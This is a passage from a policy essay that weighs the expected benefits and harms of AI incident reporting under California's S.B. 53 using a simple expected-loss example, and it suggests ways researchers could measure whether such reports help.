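The case for compute reporting also rests largely on expected harm, since its supporters want to prevent disasters that may never happen. Suppose an AI accident would cause a loss of 1,000, and reporting would cut its chance from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. Reporting would then reduce the expected loss by 5, which equals the expected loss from the rare but grave expansion described earlier. A legislator who requires reports because of a small, unmeasured chance of catastrophe can't dismiss an unmeasured chance of grave misuse merely because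 it is small.

Researchers could soon start collecting evidence on the benefits. For each incident reported under S.B. 53, they could ask California's Office of Emergency Services whether officials already knew about it, how officials responded, and whether the developer would have acted without them. Researchers would also need to count reports that led to nothing.
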